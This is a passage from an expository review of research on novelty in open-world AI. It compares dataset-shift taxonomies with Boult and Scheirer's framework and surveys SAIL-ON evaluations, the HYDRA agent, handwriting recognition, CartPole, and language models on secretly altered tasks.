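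For example, suppose 20 percent of dog photographs show a spotted coat, which wolves and foxes never have, and 40 percent of wolf photographs show a pack, which dogs and foxes never form. If 10 percent of the new photographs show spotted coats, half of the animals are dogs. If another 10 percent show packs, a quarter are wolves. The remaining quarter must be something new, and we can work this out without identifying any individual fox.

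The PULSE method first estimates the relative shares of the known classes and reweights the training data to match. It then trains a second classifier to separate the new class from the reweighted data. On CIFAR-10, PULSE classified 86.1 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 67.1 percent for the original classifier. Its estimate of the new class's share was off by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, PULSE's accuracy was 63.4 percent and its estimate was off by 7.8 points.

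These results are good evidence that a principled correction is still possible when a new class appears. They are weaker evidence about real deployments, because Garg and colleagues split the same datasets at random into training and test sets. This guarantees that the known classes look the same in both, whereas snow would make them look different in deployment. PULSE also needs a large batch of unlabelled photographs that already contains the new class, so it cannot help when the first fox appears.

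### Concept shift where the data do not overlap

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a gap in the definition of concept shift. To measure how much the labelling has changed, we compare the old and new P(*y* | *x*) for each test image. But if no training photograph had snow, the old P(*y* | *x*) is undefined for snowy photographs. Any value is consistent with the training distribution, so the size of the concept shift is arbitrary.

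Chen and Xia fix this with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with as little overall movement as possible. It pairs training images with test images, mostly ones that are close together, and they compare the labels within each pair. The measured concept shift is small if most snowy dogs are paired with ordinary dogs and large if they are paired with wolves, even though nobody has changed a label.

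The result therefore depends on how the evaluator measures distance between images. Once that distance is fixed, Chen and Xia's measure has good statistical properties, including estimators that approach the true value as the sample grows. But choosing the distance is the same problem the framework leaves to its users, and Chen and Xia's measure also requires the distance to be a true metric.

### Sensing, action and single events

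A taxonomy with only *x* and *y* cannot distinguish snow in the park from a new camera, because both change P(*x* | *y*). Castro and colleagues solve this by adding a third variable, *z*, for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. A different population changes P(*z*), and a new scanner changes P(*x* | *z*), which they call acquisition shift. This is close to the framework's distinction between the world state and the perceptual operator. Their model handles random sensor noise more directly than the framework does, since P(*x* | *z*) allows the same anatomy to produce different images.

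Some taxonomies, such as the one by Wibowo and colleagues for reinforcement learning, also cover actions, so only the classic scheme leaves out both sensing and action. But none of these schemes includes the agent's own verdict, so none can distinguish a fox that the classifier flagged from one it called a dog.

Dataset shift taxonomies also describe populations rather than single events. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a set of software tools, explains that drift detection tests whether a batch of data comes from the same distribution as the training data. One fox among 10,000 photographs changes the distribution by a hundredth of a percent, which no test on a batch of ordinary size would detect. Under the framework, that fox is a world novelty as soon as it appears.

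### Translating between the two

Balloch and colleagues describe adapting to novelty as a superset of adapting to domain shift, their term for a change in the source of the data, because novelty also includes changes to an environment's dynamics. This is right about what the framework can describe, provided the evaluator chooses a suitable world state. If the world state is the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) and D_world is the total variation distance between two such distributions, every shift above the threshold is a world novelty.

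This translation loses the information needed for a correction. Increasing the share of dogs from 50 to 80 percent moves 0.3 of the probability, and so does relabelling wolfdogs when they are 30 percent of the animals. Both changes have the same dissimilarity, but the first requires new weights and the second requires new labels. An evaluator could distinguish them by using a separate dissimilarity function for each factor, which would amount to building the taxonomy inside the framework. The weights would still have to come from probability theory.

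Describing novelty in terms of dataset shift is harder, because whether a particular fox is novel depends on what came before it, and a probability distribution contains no record of that. Extending the joint distribution to include the world state, the agent's internal state and its action would only describe how often the agent flags foxes, and a change in that rate would be a shift.

The names also don't match one to one. The framework classifies both an increase in dogs and the relabelling of wolfdogs as imperceptible and ignored, although the taxonomies separate them. Yang and colleagues count a fox as a semantic shift whatever it looks like, but in the framework it can be unanimous or imperceptible, depending on whether it can be distinguished from a dog in the camera's images.

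## Detecting, characterizing and accommodating novelty

Identifying the type of a change doesn't tell an agent how to cope with it. Research on open worlds usually divides that job into three stages. Suppose the cart in CartPole becomes ten times heavier:

- Detection: the agent concludes that something is novel, because the cart moves less than it predicted.
- Characterization: the agent works out what has changed, in this case that the cart's mass has risen from 1 to 10.
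- Accommodation: the agent changes its behaviour until it balances the pole about as well as before.

An agent can succeed at one stage and fail at another. It may notice that the cart is sluggish but never find out why. It may also settle on the wrong reason, such as weaker pushes, and still balance the pole, because a heavy cart and a weak push affect the cart's motion similarly.

### From labelling to explicit knowledge

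Bendale and Boult's open world recognition system already had these stages in its novelty detector, labelling process and incremental learner, though the learner can only add classes. The stages run in a fixed order, and people label only the inputs that the detector has flagged, so the system never learns from a raccoon it mistook for a dog.

*A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the stages for an agent with explicit knowledge. The agent's knowledge base, *K*, contains facts and rules in first-order logic. The agent uses *K* to derive new facts and make plans, and after each action it compares what it senses, σ, with what it expected.

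1. Detection: the agent checks whether σ contradicts *K*, differs from a prediction or contains something it has never met.
2. Characterization: if σ contradicts *K*, the agent removes the smallest set of facts, Φ, that restores consistency. It then derives what follows from *K* − Φ together with σ.
3. Accommodation: the agent adds these conclusions to *K* and makes a new plan.

They tested this in Polycraft, a version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials to make a pogo stick. In one experiment, a fence appeared around the crafting table just as the agent obtained the last ingredient. *K* listed the squares next to the table as air, so the fence contradicted it. The agent dropped the facts about air and recorded that a fence is a material. Its rules treat any material as breakable unless *K* lists it as unbreakable, so it planned a route through the fence. It needed 90.4 steps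 on average, compared with 87.7 without the fence. If the fence had been unbreakable, the failed attempt to break it would have counted as a second novelty.

Muhammad and colleagues use a narrower definition of novelty than Boult and Scheirer. They count something as novel to an agent only if the agent can neither remember it nor derive it from what it knows. For example, a robot that has seen a red cube and a blue ball would not find its first red ball novel if it could combine the two ideas. Something the agent has forgotten and can't derive would be novel again, whereas Boult and Scheirer's framework keeps a record of every past state, whether or not the agent remembers it.

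### Which stages the framework defines

Boult and Scheirer's framework defines detection through *N*, the set of internal states in which the agent has concluded that the world is novel. The oracle can check this conclusion against the world and the observation. Under the framework's test for accommodation, a novelty is managed if regret stays below a tolerance, however the agent achieves this. The framework does not provide a method for doing so.

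The theory leaves characterization undefined. An agent that correctly attributes the change to the heavier cart and one that wrongly attributes it to weaker pushes can both be in *N*, and the definitions don't distinguish them. An evaluator could divide *N* into one part for each kind of change, then check whether the part the agent is in matches the actual difference between the old and new world states. This would require the evaluator and the agent's designers to agree beforehand on a list of kinds of change.

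### How SAIL-ON scored its agents

Holder and colleagues describe how evaluators in DARPA's SAIL-ON program ran trials. The evaluators compared each agent with a baseline, a state-of-the-art agent with no means of handling novelty. Both agents trained on ordinary instances of a task, such as games of Monopoly. Each trial began with more ordinary instances, and the evaluators then introduced a novelty at an unannounced point. They ran many trials and varied when the novelty appeared.

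Three metrics measure detection: the share of trials in which the agent reports novelty only after it has begun, the share with a false alarm before it begins, and the average number of instances before detection, counted only over correctly detected trials. This last restriction can make a better detector look slower. If an agent detects the novelty in seven of ten trials, after 3 instances each time, its average delay is 3. If a second agent does the same and also detects the novelty in two harder trials, after 30 instances each, its average delay is 9.

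The other metrics concern performance:

reaction performance = agent's score after novelty / baseline's score before novelty

task improvement = agent's score after novelty / (agent's score after novelty + baseline's score after novelty)

Suppose the baseline scores 0.80 before the novelty and 0.30 after it, and the agent scores 0.60 after it. Reaction performance is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, so the agent reaches three quarters of the baseline's score before the novelty. Task improvement is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67, where 0.5 would mean that the agent only matched the baseline.

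Neither formula includes the agent's own score before the novelty, so an agent that drops from 0.80 to 0.60 gets the same two results as one that scores 0.60 throughout. Task improvement also reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the baseline falls to zero, even if the agent scores only 0.01. The evaluators computed both metrics separately for the first 10 percent of instances after the novelty, and task improvement for the last 10 percent as well. These figures help distinguish an agent that recovers gradually from one that the novelty barely affects.

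### Two lessons from the program

Holder and colleagues report that how well agents reacted to novelty did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Some agents never adapted but still did well, because their methods did not rely on the details that had changed. They also report that being able to characterize novelty did not significantly improve an agent's ability to adapt. They give no figures for either finding.

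To evaluate the Polycraft agent, an independent team devised 180 novel scenarios without knowing how the agent worked. The agent detected 84.5 percent of the novelties and never raised a false alarm. The difficulty levels in the table refer to how hard the novelty is to use. For example, a new axe might be in the agent's inventory, on the ground, or available only as a recipe.

| Novelty | Difficulty | Detected (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
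|---|---|---|---|
| new kind of object | easy | 98.4 | 91 |
| new kind of object | medium | 100 | 86 |
| new kind of object | hard | 89.8 | 77 |
| changed property | easy | 68.1 | 85 |
| changed property | medium | 64.0 | 76 |
| changed property | hard | 65.3 | 76 |

At the hard level, the agent detected far fewer changed properties than new objects but completed almost the same share of tasks. One novelty it missed was a change in the material of the boundary walls, about which it had no expectations. Walls of another material probably make little difference to someone building a pogo stick. (Muhammad and colleagues also give an overall completion rate of 56 percent, which cannot be an average of the six rates in the table.)

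The lesson about characterization may partly reflect the kind of characterization SAIL-ON required. In the final phase, agents had to classify novelties using a hierarchy of eight types, such as "objects", "goals" and "environment". One of the program's chess examples of an environment novelty is a rule that pushes every piece forward one square every three turns. A player can plan for this novelty if they know the rule, but not if they know only its type.

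### Agents that repair their own models

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, which characterizes novelty in this more precise way. HYDRA plans with an explicit model of its environment. For a three-dimensional version of CartPole, the model includes the cart's mass, the pole's length, gravity and the strength of a push. HYDRA simulates its plan and computes an inconsistency score by comparing the result with what happened. If the score exceeds a threshold, it searches for a repair by changing quantities in the model in fixed steps and rerunning the simulation. It favours repairs that need few steps.

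When the cart became ten times heavier, HYDRA's performance fell to about 40 percent. One repair it found was to add 9 to the cart's mass, which was exactly the right correction. HYDRA recovered to about 100 percent in as few as six episodes. A deep Q-network, a standard learning agent without an explicit model, fell to about 20 percent. It kept training but took 300 episodes to reach about 40 percent.

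HYDRA can repair only the quantities its designers listed, and it assumes that a novelty has a single cause. Data from one episode can also lead it to make a wrong repair. This sometimes happened when pushes became four times as strong, and HYDRA corrected the repair after further episodes.

*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name whose model of the world is a computer program. When the world stops behaving as the program predicts, the agent looks for changes to the program that would explain the new observations, then plans with the altered version. It can therefore change the model's rules as well as its numerical values. Loyall and colleagues report that the agent regained its pre-novelty performance and sometimes exceeded it. The test domains included Monopoly and VizDoom, a simulated shooting game.

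Holder and colleagues also describe a system by Shivam Goel and others that combines planning with reinforcement learning and computer vision. A violated expectation starts both detection and adaptation. The Polycraft paper, which Goel co-wrote, had concluded that its agent needed to explore novelties actively. For example, an agent that finds a new axe could try it on a tree to learn what it does.

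### Detection with a learned world model

Other agents learn a model of their environment from data. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) use such a model to detect novelty without a manually tuned threshold. They argue that tuning one requires some idea of what novelties to expect.

Their main tests use a version of Dreamer, which compresses each image and the history before it into an internal description of the current situation. The method asks how far this description is from three others that the model produces with less information: from the history alone, from the image alone, and from neither. It measures each gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and flags a novelty unless

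gap with history alone ≤ gap with neither − gap with image alone

In familiar conditions, the history predicts the next image well, so the left side, which is the gap with history alone, is small. Suppose the gaps are 0.5 with history alone, 4 with neither and 1 with the image alone. The condition holds because 0.5 is less than 4 − 1 = 3. If lava then appears where the model expected floor, the gaps might become 5, 4 and 3, in the same order. The condition now fails because 5 is greater than 4 − 3 = 1, and the agent reports a novelty.

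The inequality still sets a cut-off, even though nobody has to tune it. Doubling the right side, for example, would give a more tolerant detector that also needs no tuning. Another weakness is that the method tests each image separately, although Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelties as permanent changes, unlike one-off sensor errors. A single corrupted image could therefore trigger the test too.

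The experiments cover only detection, since the agents never retrain after the change. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) concludes that detecting novelty significantly benefits planners that use learned world models.

### Whether each stage needs the one before

The experiments with HYDRA and the deep Q-network show that an agent can adapt to a novelty without first detecting it, contrary to Zollicoffer and colleagues, who state that detection must come before halting or adapting. An agent does need to detect a novelty to halt because of it.

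| Case | Detected | Characterized | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, gravity doubled | no | no | no significant drop |
| Q-network that keeps training, heavier cart | no | no | slow, partial recovery |
| HYDRA, collapsing platform | yes | no | partial recovery |
| HYDRA, heavier cart | yes | yes | full recovery |
| HYDRA, gravity eight times as strong | yes | no | no recovery |

In the first case, HYDRA attempted no repairs and lost almost no performance. Whether this counts as accommodation depends on the definition. If accommodation means restoring lost performance, HYDRA had almost nothing to restore. Muhammad and colleagues define accommodation as making use of a characterization, so the sequence is necessary by definition. But the case shows that an agent can perform well in a changed world without completing any of the stages.

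The Q-network is a clearer counterexample, because it did lose performance and regained some of it. It updates after every change in its results, whether or not anything is novel, so it has no separate detection step. This makes it slower to adapt.

The collapsing platform comes from Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds. HYDRA normally shot the lower of two pigs first, but in the novel levels this brought down a platform whose blocks shielded the other pig. HYDRA then moved the first task on its list to the end, without identifying the effect of the collapse. This reversed the order of the shots and made the levels winnable again, although the new first shot was harder and succeeded only about half the time.

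How much an agent needs to detect novelty depends on its design. Doubling the strength of the pushes cut HYDRA's performance by 80 to 90 percent until it repaired its model, whereas Boult and colleagues' simple CartPole agent tolerated stronger pushes without detecting them. This is probably because their agent chooses an action at every step by comparing two opposite pushes, while HYDRA plans up to 200 steps ahead, so errors in its model accumulate.

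Detection also matters when a novelty is an opportunity, because an agent that waits for its score to fall has no reason to investigate. In another version of the pogo stick task, trees began to yield more logs. HYDRA detected the difference from its prediction, updated its model after one episode and found shorter plans. Its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000.

### Language models and hidden changes

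Singh and colleagues had language models carry out tasks on a secretly changed computer. A judge based on GPT-5.5 recorded how far each model got on the changed tasks. The table shows results for two of the seven models on the largest test set.

| Share of runs (%) | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognized the novelty | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| diagnosed it | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| revised the strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |
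| completed the task | 74.5 | 35.5 |

The two models recognized novelty equally often, so detection does not explain why GPT-5.5 completed twice as many tasks. The judge may favour its own model's way of reasoning, but the completion rates come from automatic tests.

Individual runs show that a model can succeed at one stage and fall short at another. In one task, a change in how log files stored text made ordinary searches return zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.5 identified the zeros as suspicious but repeated the search and reported that the words were absent. In another task, a stray character in a script's first line stopped the script from starting. GPT-5.4-mini identified a possible problem with that line but never inspected the character. It completed the task by running the script a different way, with only a partial diagnosis.

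Singh and colleagues also tested instructions that described the exact change but not how to respond to it. These recovered 71.7 percent of the lost performance on average. Such instructions supply both detection and characterization, so the remaining loss shows that knowing about a change is not always enough to handle it.

This large benefit seems to conflict with the lessons from SAIL-ON because the tests selected different novelties. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail, and at most 2.7 percent of the test runs succeeded by bypassing the change. SAIL-ON also included novelties that some agents could ignore, and a correct description of those helps much less.

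Training that includes changed tasks helps a model with new changed tasks more than training on ordinary tasks alone. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on other ordinary tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on changed tasks. When half of the training tasks were changed versions of the other half, success on new changed tasks reached 29.5 percent. It reached 37.9 percent when the model also had to label each action during training as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding rewards for particular patterns of these labels did little to improve success further, and rewarding exploration that followed a diagnosis reduced it to 25.1 percent.

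## How teams in the SAIL-ON program applied the framework

Each domain chapter of Boult and Scheirer's book, from CartPole to Monopoly, applies the framework to one kind of task. The chapters follow a shared plan that includes experiments to validate each theory's predictions. Definitions can vary in usefulness but can't be true or false, so experiments can support or undermine the framework mainly by testing these predictions.

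### A theory of novelty for handwriting

*Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* covers three tasks. Transcription turns the image of a line of text into characters. Writer identification names the person who wrote the line or returns "unknown". Appearance identification sorts pages by overall look, such as clean scan, noisy scan or antique paper.

| Part of the framework | Choice for handwriting |
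|---|---|
| world | pages of handwriting |
| perceptual operator | a camera, then software that extracts features |
| observation | the extracted features |
| world dissimilarity | labels, which show whether a character, writer or appearance is new |
| observation dissimilarity | a distance between features, which depends on the agent's design |
| world regret | the agent's errors, measured against the labels |
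| observation regret | the loss the agent minimizes in training |
| experience | the training set |

For transcription, world regret can be the share of characters or words that the agent gets wrong. For the other two tasks, it comes from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the agent gave each answer for each true label. The team summarized this table with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the answers carry no information about the labels and 1 if the two match perfectly.

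These choices illustrate the framework's types of novelty. The microscopic composition of the paper is an imperceptible novelty because a camera cannot capture it. Text in a new language with a familiar alphabet is a managed novelty because the agent can still transcribe it letter by letter.

When the team applied the framework, several of its parts were no longer distinct. A writer is either in the record or not, so a dissimilarity based on labels is in effect 0 or 1, and any threshold in between gives the same result. The team also calculated dissimilarity from the confusion matrix, which compares the agent's answers with the labels. This measures the agent's mistakes rather than the difference between two pages, so dissimilarity becomes the same as regret.

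Because the study treats agent novelty and observation novelty as the same, only four of the framework's eight combinations remain. They match the four outcomes of any ordinary detector: unanimous novelty is a hit, imperceptible and ignored novelty is a miss, faux novelty is a false alarm, and no novelty is a correct rejection.

The team assigned experience and observation regret to the agent instead of the evaluator. Experience is whatever the agent trained on, and observation regret is the agent's loss function. The team left out actions and the state recognition function because a classifier only reports a label. They also described an agent that would need both, a robot that opens old books, turns the pages and zooms its own camera.

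### The handwriting agent

The baseline agent has one module for each task. A neural network transcribes each line of text, processing it as a sequence. One of its outputs means "novel character", and the team trained that output on crossed-out words and accented French letters. Two Extreme Value Machines, the classifiers that set a separate range around each stored sample, handle the other tasks. One identifies the writer and the other identifies the appearance.

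The team compared several kinds of features for these two classifiers. Some came from the transcription network and some from ResNet50, a network trained on ordinary photographs. Others were histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed summary of edge directions in the image. The data were English lines from the IAM dataset and French lines from the RIMES dataset.

| Task and features | Correct answers (%) | Correct verdicts on novelty (%) |
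|---|---|---|
| transcription (characters) | 94.9 | 96.6 |
| writer, edge directions | 65.2 | 87.5 |
| writer, transcription network | 70.6 | 43.8 |
| writer, ResNet50 | 69.4 | 42.3 |
| appearance, edge directions | 78.7 | 63.9 |
| appearance, ResNet50 | 40.6 | 6.3 |

The hand-designed features seem to detect novelty much better than the learned ones. With ResNet50's features, the writer classifier made no mistakes on its training data, which suggests that it had memorized the samples.

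However, some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. An agent that correctly names a writer has also correctly judged whether the writer is new, so the right-hand column should never be lower than the middle one in the writer and appearance rows. It is lower in four of those five rows, so the two columns must have been calculated with different data, thresholds or definitions.

Another weakness of the writer task is that the writers in RIMES aren't identified, so the team counted every French line as the work of an unknown writer. A detector could therefore gain accuracy by telling the two collections apart, without using any differences between individual writers' handwriting.

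### 55,000 tests

Each test in the larger evaluation simulated a stream of 512, 768 or 1,024 lines of text. The stream began with ordinary lines by 50 known writers and later mixed in lines with a novelty, usually of one kind: an unknown writer, altered letters, a new pen or a new background. The team varied six conditions, including when the novelty began and how densely it occurred. They built about 5,500 tests and ran each in ten different orders.

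For comparison, they trained two closed set networks, one to transcribe lines and one to identify writers. The transcription network got 85 percent of characters right on ordinary lines but only 47 percent on novel ones, while the open world agent's accuracy fell only from 82 to 62 percent. At identifying writers, the agent was less accurate than the closed set network on ordinary lines (72 versus 99 percent) and no better on novel ones (22 versus 24 percent).

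Results for individual changes suggest a reason.

| Change | Flagged as novel (%) | Characters correct (%) | True writer in top three answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| noisy background | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| larger letters | 99 | 33 | 2 |
| blue ink | 98 | 78 | 53 |
| antique paper | 40 | 80 | 39 |
| inverted brightness of the writing | 33 | 71 | 94 |

Lines in blue ink came from the 50 known writers, so the agent should have flagged the ink and still named the writer. However, its writer classifier has a single "unknown" output, which it probably used when a known writer's ink was an unfamiliar colour. In those cases, the agent detects the novelty but fails to identify the writer.

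The table also shows that how often the agent detected a novelty did not indicate how much the novelty harmed its performance. The agent flagged blue ink and background noise almost equally often, but only the noise ruined the transcription. It missed inverted writing two times out of three, yet still ranked the true writer in its top three as often as it did on ordinary lines. By that measure, inverted writing was a managed novelty for writer identification, and one that the agent mostly ignored. The low detection rate for antique paper is less surprising, because the training data included some.

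### A prediction about similar handwriting

The team predicted that an unknown writer would be easier to detect the more their style differed from that of every known writer. They measured style by the slant and size of the letters, the spacing between words and the pressure of the pen. They then took the distance to the closest known writer, which applies the framework's nearest-experience rule to handwriting.

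The experiment gave the prediction little support. The correlation between total distance and detection was 0.12, so distance accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation. Pen pressure had the highest correlation, at 0.14, and the correlation for word spacing was slightly negative. The team suggested that the unknown writers were too similar and that the chosen attributes missed essential parts of a writer's style.

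Both explanations are plausible, and the measurements had another problem. The team estimated pen pressure from the average brightness of the ink, so a paler pen had the same effect as a lighter hand. When the agent had to characterize novelties, it could not distinguish a new pen from a change in pressure. The dissimilarity function used features that were convenient to compute, and the agent's classifier used different ones, so there was no strong reason to expect the two to agree.

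### CartPole with moving balls

Boult and colleagues' 2022 study of the Weibull-Open-World agent used a three-dimensional CartPole in which balls fly around the arena and can knock the pole over. The simulator has roughly 200 adjustable properties. The agent observes between 37 and 73 numbers, including the position and velocity of the cart, the pole and each ball. At each step it pushes the cart in one of four directions or does nothing. An evaluation team at another organization chose the novelties and kept them secret.

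The evaluators could change the balls, their motion, relations between things in the arena, or interactions. Each type of change had its own world and observation dissimilarity functions. The agent's designers did not know these functions, so they built their own dissimilarity measure with 64 dimensions, such as starting positions, velocities, and the gaps between the agent's predictions and what happened.

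The original framework had left its thresholds open, and this study fills that gap. The designers ran 3,000 ordinary trials and fitted a Weibull curve to the 100 most extreme values in each dimension. For a chosen probability *p*, the curve gives a threshold:

threshold = location + scale × (−ln(1 − *p*))^(1/shape)

If the location is 0, the scale 4 and the shape 2, and *p* is 0.99, the threshold is 4 × √4.61, or about 8.6. The agent combined the probabilities from all dimensions, compared their distribution over an episode with that of ordinary episodes, and accumulated the evidence across episodes. It never raised a false alarm, while a version that assumed bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions did so in about a quarter of the trials, because some of the quantities take extreme values more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

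| What changed | Trials detected (%) | Time balanced, look-ahead agent (%) | Time balanced, deep Q-network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the balls | 100 | 74 | 60 |
| how the balls move | 100 | 47 | 48 |
| relations | 3 | 87 | 72 |
| interactions | 1 | 90 | 78 |

The designers made two predictions about the types, and both failed. They expected changes in relations, such as a tilted floor, to show up as errors in predicting the cart and pole. They took "interactions" to mean contact between the balls and the cart, so they expected their collision counts to reveal any change in them. They later suspected that the interactions were between balls, which the agent could not recognize because it pooled the data from all of them.

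Boult and Scheirer predict that novelty should be harder to handle where the world and the observation differ. These misses do not test that prediction, because the observation included every ball's position and velocity, so the agent probably had the information about interactions and discarded it. The undetected changes also did almost no harm, so they were hard to detect but easy to handle, a distinction the prediction does not make.

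The evaluators' levels of difficulty are similarly ambiguous. Boult and colleagues describe "hard" novelties as those with a smaller world dissimilarity, which should make them harder to detect. In the tests with changed motion, the agent took 15 episodes on average to detect the easy novelties and only 4 to detect the hard ones. It kept the pole balanced 63 percent of the time with the easy novelties and 32 percent with the hard ones. In practice, "hard" seems to have meant a larger change, which hurt the agent's performance more and was therefore easier to notice.

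### Images, activities, text and Monopoly

The theory for image classification served as the template for the handwriting theory. In image classification, pictures arrive in no meaningful order, and the agent's only action is to report a label. Boult and Scheirer predicted that photographs with several possible labels would cause difficulty, and Li and colleagues' results fit that prediction. The prediction also concerns the size of the labelled object, which Li and colleagues did not vary.

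Some of the handwriting researchers also applied the framework to video. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) starts with 400 labelled activities from the Kinetics video collection and adds new ones from its later releases. The world's experience is the clips in the order they are presented, and that order takes the place of the transition function. Besides naming activities, the classifier can rank clips by priority for human labelling. The ranking affects what the classifier learns but not which clip comes next.

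Prijatelj and colleagues cite the framework's definition of nuisance novelty but also apply the term to anything irrelevant to the task, such as a dancer's shirt in a new colour. Under the framework, the shirt would be a managed novelty if the classifier still outputs "dancing".

Text needs a different sort of dissimilarity. *Semantic Novelty Detection and Characterization in Factual Text Involving Named Entities* (Ma, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence saying that Elon Musk acted in a sitcom. Many people act in sitcoms, but it is surprising for the chief executive of a technology company to do so. Methods that look for new topics perform poorly on such sentences because the novelty is in the relation between the person and the programme. As in the red ball example, familiar parts are combined in a new way. A model that reasons about these relations, using background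 knowledge about the people and things in the sentence, beat ten other methods by large margins. This is good evidence that the choice of dissimilarity matters for text, although the experiment compared detection methods and did not test a prediction of the framework.

In *Multi-agent game domain* (2023), Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues apply the framework to a simulated game of Monopoly between one learning agent and three opponents with fixed strategies. In a related study of ordinary play, *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021), standard learning agents won at least 25 percent more games than the best fixed strategy.

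An agent that learns to play well under the usual rules may not play well under new ones. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) argues that such agents would need retraining after any novelty, even a change in Monopoly rents, and favors agents that plan. This is probably too sweeping, since a small rise in rents may leave most good decisions unchanged. But Boult and colleagues describe an agent that stores the rules of Monopoly in a graph and adapts to novelties such as higher property prices faster than a standard learner trained from scratch.

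### A military scenario

SAIL-ON sorted its test novelties using a hierarchy of eight types, separate from the framework's own. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) used this hierarchy to plan tests for an AI agent that controls a simulated fighter jet. The agent has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. In the basic novelty, the missiles' range increases. An agent that does not recognize the change keeps sending jets along the old route and loses them.

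They propose to draw the new range at random from one of three normal distributions, with these means and standard deviations:

- easy: 50 km and 2 km
- medium: 55 km and 2.5 km
- hard: 60 km and 3 km

Because the distributions overlap, an "easy" missile would outrange a "medium" one about 6 percent of the time, and a "medium" one would outrange a "hard" one about 10 percent of the time. Chadwick and colleagues note that uniform distributions can avoid such overlaps, and they began their own testing with fixed values.

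They also consider an agent that models missiles as having a maximum range of 50 km and then meets one that flies 51 km. They call this technically novel but probably a nuisance novelty, because it is unlikely to affect the agent. Under the framework it would be a managed novelty instead, and whether 51 km is novel at all depends on a threshold they do not set. If the old range were 50 km, half of their easy missiles would fly no further than the old ones.

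None of the eight types is specifically for perception. A broken sensor that sends no data is classified under "relations", and one that sends false data under "interactions". The framework more naturally treats both as changes to what the agent observes, while the missiles and the ammunition store stay the same.

The planned scoring gives 1 point for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for returning safely without destroying it, and 0 for failure. Chadwick and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean that the agent accurately detected and characterized the novelty. This inference is unsafe because a jet whose usual route happened to stay outside the longer range would also score 1, just as the simple CartPole agent coped with stronger pushes without detecting them. Chadwick and colleagues plan to add SAIL-ON's general metrics, which measure detection separately.

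### Perceptual and interactive domains

In *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, Scheirer divides SAIL-ON's domains into perceptual domains, such as handwriting, where the agent only senses, and activity domains, such as CartPole, where its actions change what happens next. He recommends that an agent in a perceptual domain extract features, detect novel inputs, cluster these into new categories and learn the categories. In an activity domain, he recommends that it detect and characterize the novelty and then revise its plan.

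The two kinds of domain also make different parts of the framework hard to apply. Nobody can list everything relevant about a page or a video, so the evaluator relies on labels, which show that a writer is new but not how different the writer is. A simulator's settings are all available as numbers, so the evaluator can measure exactly how far the world has changed, but still has to find out whether the change matters.

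Regret is simpler in perceptual domains. A line of text usually has a correct transcription, so the best available answer has no errors, and regret equals the error rate. In CartPole with moving balls, Boult and colleagues define regret as the share of time the pole was not balanced. This measures loss rather than regret, because it includes failures that no action could have prevented. They acknowledge that the cart cannot escape fast balls aimed at it. When the balls' motion changed, the look-ahead agent and the deep Q-network did about equally badly, and some of that failure was probably unavoidable.

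Despite their different strategies, agents in the two kinds of domain detected novelty in similar ways. A single CartPole episode was too noisy to judge, so the agent accumulated evidence over many episodes. In the 55,000 handwriting tests, the agent judged each line partly by whether the recent lines as a group had changed. Both agents therefore depended on memory of earlier inputs, which the framework allows for by giving the agent an internal state.

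Scheirer leaves open whether the two kinds of domain can be reconciled, but cites mobile robots and programs that learn video games from the screen image as signs that they can. He also leaves open whether any existing theory of novelty makes predictions that help people design agents. The weak correlation for similar handwriting and the failed expectations about relations and interactions are reasons to doubt that one does, although in both cases the problem may be the particular dissimilarity function rather than the framework.

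## Novelty as the falsification of every known hypothesis

The CartPole and handwriting agents built up evidence over many inputs before declaring novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues formalize this practice by defining something as novel to a learner when the learner's observations have ruled out every hypothesis it holds. One can then ask how many observations it takes to rule them all out.

They build on their reduction of the framework's three spaces to one structure with a known set. The states in this structure form a measurable space, meaning that one can assign a size or a probability to sets of them. An indicator function tests whether an event *x* belongs to the known set:

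indicator(*x*) = 1 if *x* is in the known set at time *t*, and 0 otherwise

An event is novel when the value is 0, as in the framework. Here, though, the members of the known set are hypotheses, each describing a process that could have produced the observations. The corridor's wet floor was not novel under the framework because every state was familiar. It is novel here if the robot's only hypothesis is that every move works, because the first failed move refutes that hypothesis.

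The theory uses four terms:

- Identification: settling whether the observed thing belongs to the known set, either by verifying that it equals a member or by falsifying every member. Recognizing novelty is therefore one form of identification.
- Partial identification: falsifying some members while others remain undetermined.
- Observational equivalence: a set of hypotheses is observationally equivalent if the observations can neither verify nor falsify any of them.
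- Sample complexity: the number of symbols observed when the question is first settled.

Identifying information is whatever distinguishes one hypothesis from another. Prijatelj and colleagues measure it by the number of observations a procedure needs to find it. Such information may not exist. For example, if a hidden second pole in CartPole never touches anything, the hypotheses with and without it remain observationally equivalent however long the agent watches.

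### Ruling out strings one symbol at a time

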